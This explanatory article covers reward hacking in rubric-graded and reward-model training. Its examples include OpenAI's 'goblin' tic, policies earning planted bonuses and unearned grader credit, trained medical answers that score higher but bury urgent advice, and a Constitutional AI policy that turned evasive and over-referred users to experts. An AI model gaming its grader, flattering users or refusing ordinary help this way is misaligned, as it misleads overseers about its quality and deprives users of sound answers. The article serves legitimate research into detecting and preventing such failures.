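The first signs came in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar with them. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then noticed that it was concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

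The personality's system prompt was part of the cause, because it instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That figure is a share of datasets, not of individual outputs, and OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

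OpenAI published the system prompt, with some passages cut, but did not say how it built or worded the reward. The score may have come from a language model with written instructions to score playfulness, from a reward model trained on comparisons, or from a mixture of the two. If a judge was scoring playful language, a goblin metaphor would be easy for it to recognise and for the policy to produce. This is a plausible explanation for the goblins, but outsiders can't check it without the instructions.

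### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but training on one prompt can also change a model's answers to others. OpenAI found that mentions of goblins and gremlins grew during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning a goblin tripled from 2% to 6%, the share of other answers doing so might have tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%. The policy seems to have learned to use the words more in general.

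OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit of mentioning goblins. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention goblins, so the policy learns to mention them more often. Developers then use some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained on them becomes even more likely to mention goblins.

Suppose 1% of answers mention a goblin at first, and each round of reward training doubles the odds. Every new model that started from 1% would end at about 2%. But if each new model learns to imitate the previous one's answers before its own reward training, the share rises from 2.0% in the first model to 3.9% in the second and 7.5% in the third.

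GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which had become tics in the same way. GPT-5.5 also used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. These findings are consistent with the loop but do not show that it caused the increase. GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI had found the cause of the tics, so it may have included the same reward, and the account has no comparison with a model trained without the reward or without the reused answers.

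OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins.

### Planting a preference for certain words

A controlled experiment shows how quickly a policy can find an accidental preference of this kind. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on scores from a language model judge. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one planted feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could tell when the policy began to earn the bonus at the expense of the task, which happened in six of eight settings.

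The table gives the results for instruction following. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The untrained model scored 31.7 on the final test.

| Planted bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
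| None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The policy found a bonus sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers, and the same order held for the health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that as ordinary training improves the answers, it also makes such a feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Goblins may have had a similar advantage if they tended to appear in answers that were also playful in other ways. However, the experiment offered the bonus on every prompt, so it did not test whether a habit spreads to prompts where it isn't rewarded.

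### Grading against a rubric

When a language model grades an answer against a rubric, or list of criteria, the judge prompt contains the user's message, the answer and the criteria, and asks for a verdict on each one. In the version used by Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the judge marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The rubric score is

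sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Suppose a parent writes that a toddler may have eaten a mushroom from the garden. Answer A tells the parent, in three calm sentences, to call a poison centre now, keep a sample of the mushroom and not make the child vomit. Answer B spends two pages on symptoms, samples, vomiting and lawn care. It mentions that poison centres deal with many such cases but never tells the parent to call one.

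| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to call a poison centre now | 4 | yes | no |
| Tells the parent to keep a sample | 2 | yes | yes |
| Advises against making the child vomit | 2 | yes | yes |
| Lists symptoms to watch for | 2 | no | yes |
| Has a calm tone | 1 | yes | yes |
| Explains how to clear mushrooms from a lawn | 1 | no | yes |
| Score | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

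A careful judge scores A higher. If a careless judge gives B half marks on the first criterion for mentioning poison centres, B's score rises to 10/12, or 0.83, and overtakes A's.

B can also win without any grading error. Suppose the rubric had two more criteria worth 1 point each, naming a poisonous species and suggesting a fence. B meets both and A meets neither, so B leads by 10/14 to 9/14.

Many of these projects train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the group contains only A and B, the half mark is enough to reverse which one training encourages.

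### The rules for Kimi K2's grader

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the general rules that its open-weight model Kimi K2 uses to grade its own answers on tasks with no checkable solution, such as creative writing. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model compares answers in pairs under three core rules, two prescriptive rules and further criteria that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of request. Moonshot can make some criteria mandatory, but the model can otherwise weigh them against its own judgement of quality rather than adding up fixed points.

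| Rule | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | A concise answer to the question, without needless detail, and a single clear choice where the user wants one |
| Conversational fluency and engagement | Natural dialogue in a fitting tone, with useful observations and occasional follow-up questions |
| Objective and grounded interaction | Attention to the request, without remarks about the question or unwarranted praise |
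| Initial praise (prescriptive) | No compliment to the user or the question at the start |
| Explicit justification (prescriptive) | No sentence explaining why the answer is good |

The rules on objective interaction and initial praise both target flattery. The ban on self-justification is meant to stop the policy from recommending its own answer to the grader. Moonshot added the two prescriptive rules specifically to prevent reward hacking.

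All of this concerns compliments rather than agreement with a user's mistake. The wrong answer about boiling water on Everest would break none of the five rules if it left out the praise and the tip about tea. Moonshot relied on other parts of the training for accuracy. It kept updating the grader on tasks with verifiable answers and used a separate judge to look for factual claims that the context did not support.

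Moonshot acknowledges that the rules may favour confident answers even on uncertain matters, because the grader tends to penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and the rubric rewards a single decisive recommendation. Neither prescriptive rule, as printed, mentions hedging, so the grader may have been applying the ban on self-assessment more broadly than its wording requires. Hosking and colleagues found that people are poor at catching errors in assertive answers, so a user could receive an answer that contains no flattery but is overconfident and hard to recognise as wrong.

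### One broad principle or many specific ones

Well before developers wrote rubrics for individual prompts, they had to choose how specific such rules should be. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had used about ten principles. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tried a much vaguer instruction, that an AI should do what is best for humanity. For each comparison, the judge received one of nine versions of this instruction, chosen at random.

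In one experiment, Kundu and colleagues trained two reward models with 175 billion parameters on the same questions and pairs of answers, but varied the principles the judge followed. One set covered five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, and the other was the general principles. The specific principles worked slightly better at detecting those traits, though the general ones came close on some of them. The general principles did poorly on statements in which an AI insisted on its own identity, leading to the right choice nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suspect that the link between this trait and the good of humanity is less obvious.

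The general principles did better on harms that nobody had listed. A reward model trained with them on a wider range of questions recognised ordinary harmful answers more accurately than one trained on Anthropic's human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. But for the subtler traits, the approach worked only at the largest size, and reward models with 52 billion parameters or fewer did much worse.

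The team also trained policies, one of them only on the good-for-humanity reward. After about 250 steps, that policy became evasive and recommended human experts for almost any difficult question. It rated safest of the three policies tested on an automatic harmfulness score, but crowdworkers, who were instructed to mark down evasive answers, judged it worse as training continued. Adding human comparisons of helpfulness to the reward prevented the problem. The resulting policy was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with the older, more detailed principles, and it expressed less desire for power.

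A broad principle leaves the model to decide what is good for humanity. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the interpretation depends on the training text and probably varies by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that such a bias is hard to detect before a system is in use. *C3AI* (2025) tried to identify which specific principles are worth keeping, selecting 15 of Anthropic's 58 and training a model on those alone.

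### Criteria for each prompt

Recent work gives each prompt its own criteria. Weng and colleagues had GPT-5 write a weighted rubric for each prompt before training began, so that all answers to that prompt were graded by the same standard. Another model wrote small programs to check explicit requirements, such as a word limit. A judge also gave each answer an overall score out of 10, because separate criteria can miss how well an answer works as a whole.

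These additions made the same judge better at picking the preferred answer. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 66.3% to 78.1%. The largest gain, from 34.4% to 53.8%, came on prompts with precise instructions, which are the easiest to turn into criteria and programs.

Weng and colleagues then trained four policies with the combined reward and raised their average scores over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. All four policies improved on IFEval and IFBench, and those gains cannot come from pleasing a judge because both benchmarks use programs to check whether an answer followed its instructions.

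Developers can also train a reward model to follow a criterion it receives along with the answers. *Omni-Reward* used GPT-4o to write, for existing pairs of answers, a user preference that would favour one answer over the other. It combined 69,000 such examples with 248,000 ordinary comparisons and fitted the usual Bradley–Terry scores, including the stated preference in the reward model's input. The reward model can then learn to favour a brief answer when the user wants brevity and a detailed one when the user wants detail.

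On a benchmark covering text, images, video and audio, the trained model matched human judgements under a stated criterion in 73.7% of comparisons without ties. With ties allowed, it matched 65.4%, close to the 66.5% scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best commercial model tested. Reward models of this kind can use written criteria, but they still often misapply them.

### Credit for content that isn't there

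A policy trained against a rubric gets many chances to find the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often it exploits them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. The table gives the share of these criteria that all three rejected.

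| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the policy was mostly learning to get credit it had not earned. The strong grader reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, and it costs substantially more to run.

The graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something the answer only implied as stated, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the specific point. The most common single mistake, about a third of the total, was giving credit when only one of two required elements was present, even though the judge prompt explicitly told the grader to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it was missing.

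*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the same weakness on 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion. The researchers had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met the criterion and leave the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases where it had credited the full answer, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the researchers removed general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore affected the graders' decisions, but far less than it should have. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the graders look worse than they are.

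Gains of this kind can hide a real decline. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to separate test questions. Both graders' scores rose until around step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

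Their remedy is to drop a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. For example, a tidy bulleted summary earns a reward only when the criterion "well-organized" is kept. In science, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. In medicine, the gain was 2 points, and scores still fell after their peak. Dropping criteria slows the exploitation but doesn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

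### Rubrics that reward worse answers

Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can favour the wrong answer if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained on the strong grader. The three reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

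On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The reference models are also an imperfect standard, but model judges often score longer answers higher, so their higher scores for the shorter answers here are more convincing than higher scores for the longer ones would have been.

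The researchers then sorted 12,956 criteria by what they asked the judge to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something is absent. Training raised satisfaction of the first kind of criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between this imbalance and the worse answers is only a correlation, since they did not train a policy on a rebalanced rubric.

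*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. They also measured appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. In their method, ProRubric, a model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care.

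| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained, criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained, ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on summed criteria replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shortening answers by 42% did not change how appropriate they were, so length alone was not the problem.

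Grouping would also help in the mushroom example. Suppose the criteria about calling, keeping a sample and not causing vomiting form one group worth 8 points, those about symptoms and calm tone form a second worth 3, and those about the lawn, the species and the fence form a third worth 3. Answer A earns only the first group and scores 8/14. Answer B loses all 8 points for the first group but earns the other two, so it scores 6/14.

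Grouping the original criteria with ProRubric, without changing their wording, recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost in appropriateness, about as much as having the judge score the whole list at once. Policies trained either way still scored well below the untrained model, whose cautious answers met few of the detailed criteria but got the main decision right more often. Adding up the points therefore explains part of the loss, and the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise probably explain some of the rest.

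The damage also depends on the subject. In creative writing, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the policy trained on added-up criteria, and in dialogue they did so more often than not. In medicine, they preferred the untrained model. A story can still be good with an unneeded detail, but medical advice can be dangerous if the key instruction is missing or buried.

### Auditing written criteria

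The case for written criteria is strongest when developers use them to look for faults before training. Mahmoud and colleagues could count what their rubrics rewarded because the criteria were written as sentences. With an ordinary reward model, researchers have to infer what it rewards from its scores, as Revel and colleagues did.

Developers can also test a rubric by editing answers and recording how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about 1 point, so smaller changes in reward mean little.

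| Edit | Criteria added up | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless, high-risk medical test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

A developer who saw the first column would know before training that the reward raised the score for name-dropping and barely lowered it for missing advice. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system that makes such tests routine. It tests a written reward on counterexamples, repairs it, and then checks the repair against all the earlier cases, as programmers retest software after fixing a bug.

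Changing a few words can sometimes fix a criterion. Fan and Yoon discuss one for answering a patient who asks whether check-ups after a heart procedure differ by region. If the criterion reads "considers the patient's location", an answer can earn credit by remarking that guidelines vary. Changing it to "asks for the patient's location" requires the answer to ask. Their system proposes such changes during training, based on the policy's answers. It accepts a change only if the meaning stays the same and the grader's verdicts move closer to reference judgements on separate cases. Without that check, the criteria could drift towards whatever the policy already does.

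The full system raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with training on a fixed grader. The system also capped the credit for unsupported claims, changed the weights and added a second reward, so the rewording accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

All of these checks depend on someone suspecting a particular fault. Nobody writing a rubric for a playful personality would have thought to add a criterion about goblins, and a reviewer could have approved every sentence of it. OpenAI found the cause by comparing the scores of outputs with and without the word, a test that works on any reward, written or learned. It ran that test only after a safety researcher came across a few mentions of goblins and asked for the word to be included in the check, and after a later model made the goblins much harder to ignore.
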